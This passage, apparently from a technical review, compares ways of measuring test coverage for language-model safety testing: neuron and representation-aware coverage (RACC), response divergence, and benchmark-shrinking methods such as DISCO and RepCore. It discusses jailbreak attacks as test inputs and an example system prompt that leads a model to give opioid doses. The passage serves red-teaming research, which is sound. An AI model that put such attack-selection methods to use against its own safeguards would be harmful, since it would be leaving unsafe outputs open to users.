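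The runs that replaced 500 of the ordinary questions are a fairer comparison because they kept the set the same size. Replacing the questions with paraphrases lowered neuron coverage by 4.04 per cent on average, and replacing them with attacks raised it by 10.67 per cent. The rise for attacks was therefore not due to set size alone.

Zhou and colleagues concluded that neuron coverage and top-k coverage were the most effective of the five. Both changed little with paraphrases but more with attacks, and behaved similarly across models. NLC separated attacks from paraphrases even more clearly on average, but its rise for attacks ranged from 5.07 per cent in Llama to 108.73 per cent in OPT. Neuron coverage was stable partly because its activation threshold was tuned for each model, at 0.1 for OPT, 0.25 for Llama, 0.75 for Pythia and 50 for Gemma.

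The attention layers separated attacks from paraphrases better than the MLP layers did. Attacks raised neuron coverage by 6 to 19 percentage points more than paraphrases did in the attention layers, but by only 1 to 4 points more in the MLP layers. Top-k coverage showed the same pattern except in Llama. Neuron coverage was most useful in blocks 5 to 21 of 32 in Llama and 5 to 30 of 46 in Gemma. Top-k coverage varied less with depth and did slightly better in early blocks.

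Zhou and colleagues repeated the measurement as each model generated more tokens, and the gap between attacks and paraphrases shrank in the three larger models. The last token of the prompt worked best, which supports recording hidden states there by default.

They also used coverage to choose tests. In three models, they kept a prompt if it raised coverage by more than an average paraphrase did, and this rule correctly sorted 84 to 91 per cent of a mixture of paraphrases and attacks. They had a language model rewrite attack prompts over five rounds, continuing each time from the version with the largest coverage gain. The fifth round produced 32 successful attacks, compared with 12 when they continued from a random version. This is some evidence that coverage can guide a search, but it comes from one model and five starting prompts, and the successes may be variations on a few faults.

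### RACC's six criteria

Wei and colleagues argue that most neurons carry information irrelevant to safety, so a criterion that treats all neurons alike will mostly measure noise. RACC stands for representation-aware coverage criteria (the first version of the paper, from February 2026, used the name RACA). It replaces neurons with a small number of directions computed from harmful prompts:

1. Choose a calibration set of 100 harmful prompts, spread evenly over the categories of harm to test.
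2. Record their hidden states at layers 15 to 18 of 32, and subtract the mean $\mu_0$ at each layer.
3. Use principal component analysis to find the 64 leading directions, $v_1, \dots, v_{64}$, of these hidden states.
4. Compute the position of each test prompt $x$ along each direction:

$$f_j(x) = v_j \cdot (h(x) - \mu_0).$$

5. Compute six coverage scores at each layer and average them over the four layers.

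The calibration set also serves as the reference set. These directions show how harmful prompts differ from one another, whereas a refusal direction contrasts refused prompts with answered ones. Many of the directions seem to correspond to topics. Wei and colleagues describe five of the ten leading components in Vicuna, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, as deception, harassment, sexual content, weapons and self-harm.

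Three of the criteria treat the $n = 64$ components separately and resemble neuron coverage, top-k coverage and k-multisection coverage. $T$ is the test set.

- **Safety feature coverage (SFC)** is the share of components that some test prompt pushes above a threshold $\epsilon$, set to 5:

$$\text{SFC} = \frac{|\{j : f_j(x) > \epsilon \text{ for some } x \in T\}|}{n}.$$

- **Top-k feature coverage (TKFC)** is the share of components that are among the $k$ strongest for some test prompt, with $k = 2$:

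$$\text{TKFC} = \frac{\left|\bigcup_{x \in T} \text{top}_k(x)\right|}{n}.$$

- **Feature intensity coverage (FIC)** divides the range of each component into $B = 10$ bins:

$$\text{FIC} = \frac{1}{nB}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (\text{number of bins of component } j \text{ that } T \text{ reaches}).$$

The other three measure coverage of combinations. They use the vector $z(x) = (f_1(x), \dots, f_n(x))$ and $M = 32$ cells, found by running k-means on the calibration prompts.

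- **Semantic cluster coverage (SCC)** is ordinary cell coverage, the share of the $M$ cells that $T$ reaches.

- **Pairwise concept coverage (PCC)** is the share of the 2,016 pairs of components that exceed a threshold $\epsilon'$ together in some prompt, with $\epsilon' = 2.5$:

$$\text{PCC} = \frac{|\{(i,j) : i<j,\ f_i(x) > \epsilon' \text{ and } f_j(x) > \epsilon' \text{ for some } x \in T\}|}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

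- **Cluster boundary coverage (CBC)** counts a cell only if it contains a test prompt far from its centre $c_m$, at a distance above $\delta = 8$:

$$\text{CBC} = \frac{|\{m : \text{some } x \in T \text{ in cell } m \text{ has } \lVert z(x) - c_m \rVert > \delta\}|}{M}.$$

CBC follows the idea behind surprise adequacy, that faults are more likely in sparse regions. It also favors prompts that lie far from the reference set instead of discarding them, so an irrelevant prompt could raise the CBC score by being unusual.

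### What raises the RACC scores

Wei and colleagues tested three chat models with about 7 billion parameters (Vicuna, Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5) on two collections of harmful prompts. SorryBench has over 400 prompts in 44 categories, and the toxic part of ORBench has thousands in ten categories. They began with a plain set of harmful prompts and added the same number of prompts of one of four kinds. They argued that coverage under a good criterion should rise most for successful attacks, less for more prompts from the same collection, and hardly at all for paraphrases or harmless instructions.

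The table shows the average rise across the three models. The RACC figure averages the six new criteria, and the neuron figure averages the five that Zhou and colleagues used.

| Prompts added | RACC, SorryBench (%) | Neuron, SorryBench (%) | RACC, ORBench (%) | Neuron, ORBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More from the same collection | 5.82 | 8.75 | 11.02 | 7.90 |
| Paraphrases | 1.74 | 7.77 | 6.74 | 21.65 |
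| Harmless instructions | 0.76 | 21.56 | 2.68 | 43.26 |
| Successful attacks | 7.67 | 9.60 | 17.89 | 12.89 |

Averaged this way, RACC put the four kinds in the intended order on both collections, while the neuron criteria rose most for harmless instructions. When harmless instructions replaced some of the harmful prompts, the RACC average fell by 4.90 per cent on SorryBench and 9.57 per cent on ORBench, while the neuron average rose by 16.76 and 30.35 per cent respectively. A tester who used the neuron average would therefore prefer the safety test with fewer harmful prompts.

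RACC also responded to the range of harms in a test set. Wei and colleagues built sets of 100 ORBench prompts from two, five or ten categories. Compared with two categories, the RACC average was 21.01 per cent higher with five and 52.23 per cent higher with ten, while the neuron average was 3.93 per cent lower with five and 1.12 per cent higher with ten. Since the sets were the same size, the rise in RACC must come from their contents. However, the default calibration set draws evenly on the collection's categories, so this result shows that RACC can measure variety among harms the tester has already listed.

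The results for a 13-billion-parameter version of Vicuna were similar but weaker. Harmless instructions raised the RACC average by 0.14 per cent on SorryBench and 1.27 per cent on ORBench, compared with 29.35 and 14.22 per cent for the neuron criteria. Successful attacks raised the RACC average by 5.88 per cent on SorryBench, more than the 3.25 per cent for ordinary extra prompts. On ORBench the two increases were almost equal, at 5.14 and 5.04 per cent.

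### Why the two experiments disagree about neuron criteria

Much of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of base set. Both groups took ordinary instructions from versions of the Alpaca dataset. Zhou and colleagues used these as the base, with attacks as the unfamiliar addition, while Wei and colleagues used harmful prompts as the base, which made the Alpaca instructions the unfamiliar addition. Coverage under the neuron criteria generally rose most for the prompts that differed most from the base. These were the most valuable tests in Zhou and colleagues' experiment but the least valuable in Wei and colleagues'.

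Results from two models in the earlier study support this explanation. OPT-125M and Pythia-12B had no training to refuse harmful requests, so attacks had no such safeguard to get around. Attacks still raised neuron coverage in both, and the 24.07 per cent rise in Pythia was the largest of the four models. Zhou and colleagues suggest that unusual templates and instructions in the attack prompts may be responsible. Their experiment did not include harmless prompts in equally unusual templates, so it could not separate the effect of an attack from the effect of strange text.

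The disagreement is narrower than the averages suggest, because neuron coverage had almost no room to rise in the RACC experiments. It was already 0.99 or 1.00 in the plain sets, and harmless instructions raised it by only 0.56 per cent on SorryBench. Most of the average rise came from top-k coverage, top-k patterns and TensorFuzz coverage. So the RACC results mainly undermine top-k coverage, which Zhou and colleagues had also recommended. On SorryBench, harmless instructions raised top-k coverage by 27.97 per cent, while successful attacks raised it by 9.48 per cent.

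In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) separated novelty from error more directly. They took 5,000 texts that a model handled correctly and made two altered copies of each, one with small changes that left the model's prediction the same and one with changes that made it wrong. They added each set of copies to the originals and compared the coverage. Across seven criteria, the copies that caused errors added only 0.32 per cent more coverage than the harmless ones. In decoder-only models, the type used for chat, boundary coverage (measured from 0 to 1) rose by 0.216 with the harmless copies and 0.221 with the copies that caused errors.

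In the same models, however, neuron coverage with a threshold of 0.75 rose more for errors (0.041) than for harmless changes (0.019). Still, the criteria mostly measured novelty, which also explains why Ren and colleagues found them useful for judging simple diversity. The criteria rose with the spread of the inputs in 26 of 33 configurations, and with the balance between categories in 30 of 33.

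How much a new system prompt raises a neuron score therefore depends heavily on which prompts are already in the test set. If the set contains 100 prompts for pharmacy assistants, a prompt for a sonnet writer will probably raise the score more than prompt C, in which one sentence about clinicians makes the model give out opioid doses.

### RACC and the four checks

RACC improves on neuron criteria by ignoring most harmless instructions. The four checks for activation-based measures (saturation, random sets of equal size, irrelevant novelty and faults) show that other problems remain.

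Two of the six criteria, SFC and PCC, were already saturated in Qwen before any prompts were added. On the plain SorryBench set, SFC was 0.99 and PCC was 1.00, and on ORBench both were 1.00. With the same threshold, SFC was between 0.49 and 0.57 in Vicuna and Llama. Qwen's hidden states probably have larger values, so a threshold that separates prompts in one model can be too low to separate them in another.

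TKFC was also useless with $k = 1$ in Vicuna, where it stayed at 0.0156, or one component in 64, for every test set. The same component was therefore the strongest for every prompt, harmful or harmless. This looks like the scaling problem in raw hidden states, where one direction dominates the others. RACC centres the hidden states but does not rescale the components.

AdaRACC, an extension in the same paper, sets the parameters automatically from the calibration set:

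| Criterion | Parameter | AdaRACC rule |
|---|---|---|
| SFC and PCC | Activation threshold | 90th percentile of the absolute activations |
| TKFC | Number of top components | Number needed to explain 95% of the variance, at least 2 |
| FIC | Number of bins | $\sqrt{N}$, rounded up |
| SCC | Number of cells | $\sqrt{10N}$, rounded up |
| CBC | Distance threshold | Mean distance to the centre plus one standard deviation |

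With $N = 100$ calibration prompts, the rules for bins and cells give 10 and 32, the same as the defaults. The percentile rule is a sensible way to handle differences in scale between models. However, AdaRACC restricts each value to the range that Wei and colleagues tried by hand, which ends at 8 for SFC, so SFC might still saturate in a model with large activations. Wei and colleagues report AdaRACC's results for Vicuna, where SFC did not saturate even without it.

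The extra prompts from the same collection serve as a random comparison set because they are equal in number to the successful attacks. In the main results, the attacks raised coverage more on average than the extra prompts did, but in the experiments on parameter settings they did not. For Vicuna on SorryBench, with the default threshold of 5, ordinary extra prompts raised SFC by 3.24 per cent and successful attacks raised it by 0.00 per cent.

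Wei and colleagues tried three settings for each of the six criteria on both collections, or 36 combinations. Attacks raised the score less than ordinary prompts did in 29 of them, more in four, and by the same amount in three. With AdaRACC's settings, attacks raised it more in only two of 12 cases, both for CBC. Wei and colleagues nevertheless write that, for the three criteria that treat components separately, attacks raise the score consistently and substantially more than ordinary prompts at every setting. In a different comparison, replacing some of the plain prompts with attacks usually raised the scores, while replacing the same number with paraphrases usually lowered them.

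The paper includes four versions of the comparison between attacks and ordinary prompts for Vicuna on SorryBench with default settings. The last row of the table averages the six criteria from the parameter experiment.

| Experiment | More from the same collection (%) | Successful attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | 7.62 | 7.63 |
| Size of the calibration set | 5.76 | 10.20 |
| Number of components | 7.65 | 7.94 |
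| Parameter settings | 7.51 | 4.53 |

The difference between the two columns ranges from about −3.0 to +4.4 percentage points, although the configuration is nominally the same. Different random samples of calibration and test prompts may explain this. A difference of two or three points between test sets in a single run is therefore weak evidence that their coverage really differs. Repeating the procedure with several calibration sets would show how large a difference has to be to be meaningful.

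**Irrelevant novelty.** RACC does best on this test, which has some practical value. Wei and colleagues mixed new harmful prompts with an equal number of paraphrases and harmless instructions, then selected batches in order of how much they raised the coverage score. They measured the area under the curve of useful prompts found, which would be about 0.5 for a random order. The RACC criteria averaged 0.646 on SorryBench and 0.613 on ORBench, while the neuron criteria averaged 0.340 and 0.403. The neuron criteria did worse than random selection because they picked the useless prompts first.

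RACC was less successful at excluding paraphrases, which raised its average on ORBench by 6.74 per cent, more than half of the 11.02 per cent rise from new harmful prompts. The harmless instructions were also an easy test, since most everyday instructions have little in common with requests about weapons or harassment. Harmless prompts on sensitive subjects would be harder. In one example, the plain ORBench prompt that raised PCC most was a harmless question about how the model protects user data from hackers. It pushed 24 components above the threshold and so covered 276 pairs by itself.

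Such cases raise doubts about whether the components represent harm. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) studied classifiers that use hidden states to detect malicious prompts. These classifiers did poorly on new kinds of data, and controlled experiments showed that they had learned instruction patterns and trigger words instead of harmful meaning. Simple methods that count short sequences of words performed about as well. RACC does not train a classifier, so the result does not apply to it directly, but a component that appears to represent weapons could equally be responding to the words for them. Testing harmless prompts that contain the same words would help distinguish the two possibilities.

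The closest test of fault-finding used a pool of attack prompts of which 70 per cent had failed. Wei and colleagues grouped the prompts into batches, each from a single category, and selected the batches that raised the coverage score most. After half the batches, the RACC criteria had selected an average of 110 successful attacks in 37 categories, compared with 89 in 33 categories for the neuron criteria. The area under the curve for successful attacks was 0.663 for RACC and 0.561 for the neuron criteria. A random order would score about 0.5.

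So RACC found successful attacks somewhat faster than chance. The advantage was smaller in Llama, where RACC selected 81 successful attacks in the first half, compared with 72 for the neuron criteria. The number of categories is a better proxy for distinct faults than the number of successes, but two categories can fail for the same reason, and one category can contain several faults. The category counts had no random baseline either. Since each batch came from a single category, even a random order would cover many of the 44 quickly.

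### The limits of the calibration set

RACC can be calibrated with few prompts, but 20 were too few for Vicuna on SorryBench. With ten, successful attacks raised the score by 0.73 per cent and ordinary extra prompts raised it by 1.71 per cent, although attacks should raise it more. Ten centred vectors vary in at most nine directions, so they could not produce most of the 64 components. With 20 prompts, attacks did raise the score more, by 4.56 per cent against 3.70, but replacing plain prompts with attacks still lowered it. The full expected pattern appeared with 50.

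The choice of harm categories in the calibration set matters at least as much as the number of prompts. Wei and colleagues split the ten ORBench categories into five pairs, calibrated RACC on one pair at a time, and scored test sets that each had 100 prompts from two categories. The RACC average was 10.13 per cent lower when the calibration set included only one of the two test categories than when it included both. It was 25.10 per cent lower when the calibration set included neither, and the three criteria based on combinations fell by 34.24 per cent on average in that case.

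Wei and colleagues present this as evidence that RACC measures specific safety concepts and doesn't just detect anything unusual. Suppose, though, that the calibration set covers weapons and harassment but not medical advice. Replacing some of the weapons prompts with questions about dangerous doses would probably lower the score, even if those questions exposed a new fault. A tester who selects prompts to raise the score would then move away from the harms that the calibration set omits. Full coverage means at most that the tests reach everything the calibration prompts represent.

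One way to look for omissions is to measure how much of a prompt's hidden state lies outside the 64 directions. If the columns of $V$ are those directions, the share is

$$u(x) = \frac{\lVert (I - VV^{\top})(h(x) - \mu_0) \rVert}{\lVert h(x) - \mu_0 \rVert}.$$

If a prompt's value is much higher than the values for a second set of prompts from the calibration categories, this suggests that the prompt differs in ways RACC does not track. The difference may only be in language or format, so someone has to read the prompts with high values and decide whether they represent a missing harm.

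The sign of each direction $v_j$ is arbitrary, because $-v_j$ describes the same line of variation. But SFC and PCC count only activations above a positive threshold. Suppose harassment prompts lie at +9 on some component and weapons prompts at −9. A test set with only weapons prompts leaves that component uncovered, but if a slightly different calibration set reverses the sign, the same test set covers it. The refusal direction avoids this problem because it always points from answered prompts to refused ones.

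A simple correction is to count the two ends of each component separately:

$$\text{SFC}_{\pm} = \frac{|\{j : f_j(x) > \epsilon \text{ for some } x \in T\}| + |\{j : f_j(x) < -\epsilon \text{ for some } x \in T\}|}{2n}.$$

For PCC, the same change gives four combinations per pair. Taking absolute values would also remove the dependence on sign, but harassment and weapons prompts would then count as covering the same thing. Wei and colleagues do describe $f_j$ as a magnitude, though their formula keeps the sign. The bins in FIC and the distances in SCC and CBC do not depend on the sign.

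All five baselines in the paper use neurons. *LeCov* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2024) had already proposed nine criteria for language models based on attention, neurons and uncertainty. Wei and colleagues cite these criteria but do not test them. More importantly, they do not compare RACC with an external encoder. An encoder trained for meaning should also separate everyday instructions from harmful requests and give higher scores to prompts from ten categories than to prompts from two. RACC's advantage may therefore come from its calibration set and cells, which would work in any vector space, rather than from its use of the target model's activations.

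The calibration set would also have to change for system prompts. The harmful prompts in RACC differ in what the user asks for, so the 64 directions may not reflect what an operator allows. The sentence about clinicians in prompt C could change the model's answer to the opioid question without moving its hidden state much along any of those directions. A tester could include operators' instructions in the measurement by running the same requests under many real system prompts and calibrating on the results. The largest components might then reflect the length or subject of the system prompt, so the corrections for scale and length would matter more than they did for 100 short requests. If needless refusals count as faults, the tester would also need to include harmless requests, which RACC treats as invalid by design.

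## Measuring coverage by differences in the model's responses

Using hidden states or refusal directions requires access to the target model's internals. A tester without that access can run every candidate system prompt on the same user messages and compare the outputs. The response divergence of two prompts is the numerical difference between their outputs. It measures behaviour directly, so the tester doesn't need to show that distances in another space correspond to behaviour. However, the tester has to produce the responses before knowing which prompts were worth running.

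### Three ways to compare responses

**Next-token distributions.** After a system prompt $s$ and a user message $u$, the model assigns a probability to every possible first token of its response. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares two such distributions, $P$ and $Q$:

$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = H\!\left(\tfrac{P+Q}{2}\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(P) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(Q), \qquad H(P) = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i .$$

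$H$ is the entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. The divergence is 0 bits when the two distributions are identical and 1 bit when they have no outcome in common.

This takes one pass through the model per conversation and involves no sampling noise, but the first token is a poor guide to the rest of the response. Suppose the model's answers to A start with "Please" 90 per cent of the time and "Always" 10 per cent, and these percentages are reversed for B, a paraphrase of A. The divergence between the two first-token distributions is 0.53 bits, even if the advice that follows is the same.

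The tester can reduce this problem by comparing the distributions along a whole response $y$:

$$D_{\text{tok}}(s,s') = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\text{JSD}\big(P(\cdot \mid s,u,y_{<t}),\; P(\cdot \mid s',u,y_{<t})\big).$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the part of the response before token $t$. The result depends on which prompt produced $y$, so the tester should compute it for a response from each prompt and average the two. The result is approximate if the API returns only the few most likely tokens.

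**Rates of labelled behaviours.** The tester generates several responses to each message, labels each one, and compares how often the labels occur. If the model refuses a request 90 per cent of the time under one system prompt and 50 per cent under another, the average refusal rate is 70 per cent, and

$$\text{JSD} = H(0.7) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big[H(0.9) + H(0.5)\big] = 0.881 - \tfrac{1}{2}(0.469 + 1) = 0.147 \text{ bits}.$$

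($H(0.7)$ is the entropy of a 70/30 split.) The divergence for refusals is far less than the 0.53 bits from the two opening words, although the change in refusals matters much more. Divergences are therefore comparable only within one type of measure.

With more than two labels, the method can also distinguish kinds of answer. The table gives invented rates for the opioid question under the four example prompts.

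| Response | A, pharmacy | B, paraphrase of A | C, A plus the sentence about clinicians | D, banking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines | 10% | 15% | 0% | 100% |
| Cautious general answer | 90% | 85% | 10% | 0% |
| Full dosing figures | 0% | 0% | 90% | 0% |

The divergence is 0.004 bits between A and B, 0.77 between A and C, and 0.76 between A and D. C and D share no behaviour, so their divergence is 1 bit. If the four prompts are the reference set and each prompt covers those within 0.1 bits of it, A alone covers half of the set, A and C cover three quarters, and A, C and D cover all of it. The distance-based coverage score for hidden states also works here, with the divergence averaged over all messages as the distance. For k-means, the tester can join a prompt's behaviour rates for all messages into one vector.

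**Distance between answers grouped by meaning.** Labels miss differences that the tester did not anticipate. An alternative is to group the answers by meaning, with an encoder or a language model as judge, and compute the divergence between the shares of answers in each group. The tester can also skip the groups and use distances between the answers' vectors:

$$E(s,s') = 2\,\overline{d}(s,s') - \overline{d}(s,s) - \overline{d}(s',s').$$

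$\overline{d}(s,s')$ is the average distance between an answer under $s$ and an answer under $s'$, and $\overline{d}(s,s)$ is the average distance between two different answers under $s$. Suppose the average distance is 0.30 between two answers under A, 0.30 between two answers under B, and 0.31 between an answer under A and one under B. Then $E$ for A and B is 0.02. If the average distance is 0.20 between two answers under C and 0.55 between an answer under A and one under C, $E$ for A and C is 0.60. Without the last two terms, A and B would look quite different just because the model words its answers differently each time.

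### Separating a real difference from sampling noise

Two batches of responses under the same system prompt will rarely have exactly the same refusal rate. The divergence is never negative, so chance differences always push it up. With $n$ runs per prompt and $k$ behaviours that actually occur, the average divergence between two batches from the same prompt is roughly

$$\frac{k-1}{4n\ln 2} \text{ bits}.$$

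With two behaviours, this is about 0.036 bits for 10 runs, 0.018 for 20 and 0.004 for 100.

The tester can measure the noise instead of relying on the approximation, by running each system prompt in two batches of equal size, $s_1$ and $s_2$. The corrected divergence is

$$\text{JSD}(s_1,s_1') - \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\text{JSD}(s_1,s_2) + \text{JSD}(s_1',s_2')\big].$$

Some corrected values will be negative. The tester should keep them when averaging over messages, because replacing them with zero would bring back part of the upward bias.

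To check a single difference, the tester can pool the responses under both prompts, repeatedly split them at random into two groups, and count how often the gap between the groups is at least as large as the original one. If the model refuses in 9 of 10 runs under one prompt and 5 of 10 under the other, random groups differ by at least that much 14 per cent of the time. If it refuses in 18 of 20 and 10 of 20, the divergence is still 0.147 bits, but random groups differ by at least that much only 1.4 per cent of the time.

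Comparisons over many test items need the same care. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), the model Fable 5.1 rejected 15 of 20 flawed items under one prompt and 18 of 20 under another. Four items changed from accepted to rejected and one changed the other way. Five tosses of a fair coin produce a split at least as uneven as four to one 38 per cent of the time, so the three extra rejections are weak evidence that the second prompt made a difference.

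As with hidden states, averaging over messages can hide a difference that appears with only one. Over 20 messages, the 0.77 bits between A and C on the opioid question could shrink to 0.038, about what noise alone produces with 10 runs on messages where the model sometimes refuses. The tester should therefore also examine each message separately, but this creates many chances for false alarms. A thousand system prompts form 499,500 pairs, so even if all the prompts were equivalent, a test with a 5 per cent error rate could report about 25,000 differences for a single message.

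*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) guards against such false alarms when comparing two models. A language model typically reads 20 pairs of responses and describes a possible difference between the models. A blinded test then checks that description on responses to prompts not used to form it, with a correction that limits the expected share of false discoveries to 5 per cent. A tester of system prompts could likewise look for differences in one batch of runs and test whether they recur in another.

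Always taking the most likely token removes most of the sampling noise, but it also hides how often the model would give each response when sampled. Two prompts that the model refuses 90 and 60 per cent of the time when sampled can both be refused every time, while two that it refuses 51 and 49 per cent of the time can get opposite responses.

### Costs and blind spots

Suppose a tester has 1,000 candidate system prompts and 50 user messages. Comparing first-token distributions takes 50,000 passes through the model, as many as recording hidden states. Comparing behaviour rates with 20 runs per conversation takes a million responses, which is 300 million tokens if each response is 300 tokens long. A person or a program then has to label the responses.

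After that, the tester could look for unsafe responses among the million and skip the selection. Selection is still useful if a later step takes much more work, such as review by medical experts or long conversations. It also helps if the developer will run the selected prompts on every new version of the model, although the divergences may change between versions.

The result also depends on the user messages, as it does with hidden states. An instruction that applies only when a user gives a certain password would go undetected unless a message contained that password. However, hidden states can differ even when the responses are the same. If A and C both refuse to help forge a document, their hidden states might still show that C is closer to complying, and a few more words from the user could make their responses differ.

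Even when the right message is in the set, two prompts can look alike if the tester runs them only a few times. A model that refuses 90 per cent of the time has a 12 per cent chance of refusing in all of 20 runs, and the tester then cannot distinguish it from a model that always refuses.

Labelling or grouping the answers reintroduces an external model. An encoder may place "the maximum is 40 mg" very close to "the maximum is 400 mg" and so miss a tenfold dosing error. A method can also depend on external models at several steps, any of which could discard an important difference. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) describes a method for comparing two models in which one language model lists the differences between their responses, an encoder turns these descriptions into vectors for clustering, and a language model summarises each cluster.

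Random errors by a judge make real differences look smaller. If the judge mislabels 10 per cent of responses, refusal rates of 90 and 50 per cent become 82 and 50 per cent, and the divergence falls from 0.147 to 0.085 bits. More runs would not fix this. Systematic errors can be worse, because a judge that treats every mention of a doctor as a warning could make two prompts that lead to the same advice look different.

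### Selecting tests by disagreement

The tester can use divergence to choose user messages as well as system prompts. A message that gets the same response everywhere reveals nothing about how the prompts differ. With $M$ system prompts, the formula becomes

$$\text{JSD}(P_1,\dots,P_M) = H\!\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}P_m\right) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(P_m).$$

With the rates in the table, the opioid question scores 1.14 bits. A question about closing times that the model answers the same way under all four prompts scores 0.

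*DISCO* (Rubinstein, Raible and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to benchmark questions and different models. The paper proved that, under certain assumptions, the question with the highest divergence is the most informative single question for identifying which model is answering, and therefore for estimating its score. *DISCO* then selected the questions on which the models disagreed most, using either this divergence or a simpler measure, and trained a predictor to estimate a new model's full benchmark score from its answers to those questions.

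On MMLU, a benchmark of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, using 100 questions selected this way produced a ranking of new models that had a correlation of 0.987 with their true ranking. With 100 random questions and the same type of predictor, the correlation was 0.933. Requiring the selection to include equal numbers of questions from each of the 57 subjects lowered the correlation from 0.987 to 0.978. Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that the questions need not be varied if the responses to them vary.

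That conclusion may not carry over to finding faults, because the messages at the top could all expose the same fault, as with Clotho's ranking. DISCO also needs many models to measure disagreement. The correlation of 0.987 came from 382 models, and it fell to 0.787 with ten. Scoring new models on 100 random questions gave 0.916 and required no other models. A tester who measures disagreement between only ten system prompts may face a similar problem.

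DISCO works with fixed answer choices because it needs a probability for each. For open-ended responses, behaviour labels could replace the choices, but the responses would have to be sampled and labelled. *PromptSplit* (Lotfian, Jalali and Farnia, 2026) handles free text and images without predefined choices. It computes a weighted difference between matrices for two generative models and uses the eigenvectors of that difference to find the kinds of prompt on which the models disagree. With an approximation, the computation grows linearly with the number of prompts. A tester could use the same method to compare one model under two system prompts, though the published experiments compare different models.

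Some evidence suggests that disagreement points to faults. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested five OpenAI models against the company's published rules for model behaviour. Cases where all the tested models broke the rules were 5 to 13 times more common in scenarios with high disagreement between models. But many of these scenarios put two rules in direct conflict, and the three language models that judged compliance agreed only moderately with each other. Some of the violations may therefore come from unclear rules rather than defects in the models.

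A tester who selects messages only by disagreement will drop any message that gets the same dangerous answer under every system prompt, because that message scores 0. Keeping some randomly chosen messages in the set reduces this risk. Selecting system prompts by disagreement does not carry the same risk, because if two prompts always lead to the same unsafe answer, testing either one will reveal it.

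### Hidden states against response patterns

Hidden states may describe a test better than the response does, because two identical responses can come from different computations. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning More from Less*, compared the two for benchmark questions. They wanted a few questions that would predict a model's score on the whole benchmark, with only ten other models to learn from. Two of the existing methods they tested use only patterns of right and wrong answers:

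- **AnchorPoints** lists which models answered each question correctly, clusters these lists and picks a representative question from each cluster.
- **GP-IRT** estimates properties such as the difficulty of each question and the ability of each model. It uses them to correct the score on the selected questions.

Their own method, RepCore, uses hidden states:

1. Ten source models answer every question. RepCore records whether each answer is right and the final-layer hidden state of the last output token.
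2. A separate linear map for each model, followed by a small network that all ten share, reduces each hidden state to 32 numbers. RepCore trains both to predict whether the answer was right.
3. It averages the 32 numbers over the ten models, clusters the questions and picks the one closest to each centre.
4. A new model answers only the selected questions, and a regression estimates its score on the rest.

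Zhang and colleagues tested this on five benchmarks, each with 90 to 101 models, and averaged the results over ten random choices of source models. The table gives the rank correlation between estimated and true scores on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems.

| Method | 10 questions | 20 questions | 50 questions | 200 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.702 | 0.815 | 0.917 | 0.979 |
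| AnchorPoints | 0.739 | 0.802 | 0.840 | 0.824 |
| GP-IRT | 0.750 | 0.839 | 0.896 | 0.973 |
| RepCore | 0.763 | 0.872 | 0.938 | 0.982 |

RepCore did best at every size, but its lead over random selection shrank from 0.057 with 20 questions to 0.021 with 50 and 0.003 with 200. The lead was also smaller when the source models were old and the new models recent, as they would be in practice. In that setting, with 30 questions, RepCore averaged 0.853 over the five benchmarks and random selection averaged 0.845, and random selection did better on two of the five.

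The methods in the whole-method comparison also estimate scores differently, so it does not isolate the effect of using hidden states. In a more controlled test, Zhang and colleagues kept RepCore's regression and replaced only the vectors used for clustering. With 30 questions, right/wrong patterns gave an average correlation of 0.850 and hidden states gave 0.868. One reason is that ten right/wrong answers can form only 1,024 patterns, and GSM8K has more questions than that, so some questions must share a pattern. The behaviour rates of a system prompt over 50 messages would be much more detailed, so hidden states might have less of an advantage over them.

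The result supports using hidden states, but it may not apply to the method described for system prompts. RepCore reads the hidden states after the model has finished answering, so the model still has to generate responses. It also trains the 32 numbers on right/wrong labels, which the coverage scores computed from hidden states don't use. To get the same benefit for system prompts, a tester might first need many responses labelled as safe or unsafe.

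After training, the hidden states still captured more than question difficulty. On a benchmark of reasoning tasks, the largest component correlated at about 0.46 with the share of models that answered a question correctly. But even among questions of similar difficulty, the components strongly separated types of task.

RepCore can work when some hidden states are unavailable, if other models behave similarly. Zhang and colleagues withheld the hidden states of half the source models and estimated them from models with similar right/wrong patterns. When they chose that half at random, the average correlation fell only from 0.842 to 0.833. When they chose the models with the most distinctive answers, it fell to 0.805, below the 0.818 for random selection of questions. If testers use an open-weight model in place of a proprietary one, the substitute may therefore work worst where the proprietary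 model behaves most unusually.

These results all concern predicting scores, and a set of questions that predicts scores well may be poor at finding faults. RepCore picks the question closest to the centre of each cluster because it best represents the others. A question near the edge that exposes a rare fault has little effect on the average score, so selecting it would do little to improve the prediction.

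### Neuron coverage as a way to select questions

*EffiEval* (Wang, Ying and colleagues, 2025) also uses internal activations to shrink benchmarks, but it returns to neuron coverage. It counts a neuron as active if the neuron's contribution to the tokens of the model's response exceeds a threshold. This criterion is more closely tied to the model's behaviour than a high output alone. EffiEval then repeatedly adds the question that activates the most neurons not yet covered. It uses the activations of one model, usually Llama 3.1 8B, to choose the questions for all the others.

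They compared EffiEval with random selection and with k-means on vectors from an external encoder, text-embedding-3-large. The table shows rank correlations for 17 models.

| Benchmark and number of questions | Random | External encoder | EffiEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 100 | 0.953 | 0.950 | 0.992 |
| MMLU, 100 | 0.957 | 0.958 | 0.969 |
| MMLU, 2,082 | 0.994 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| ARC (science questions), 409 | 0.986 | 0.993 | 0.987 |

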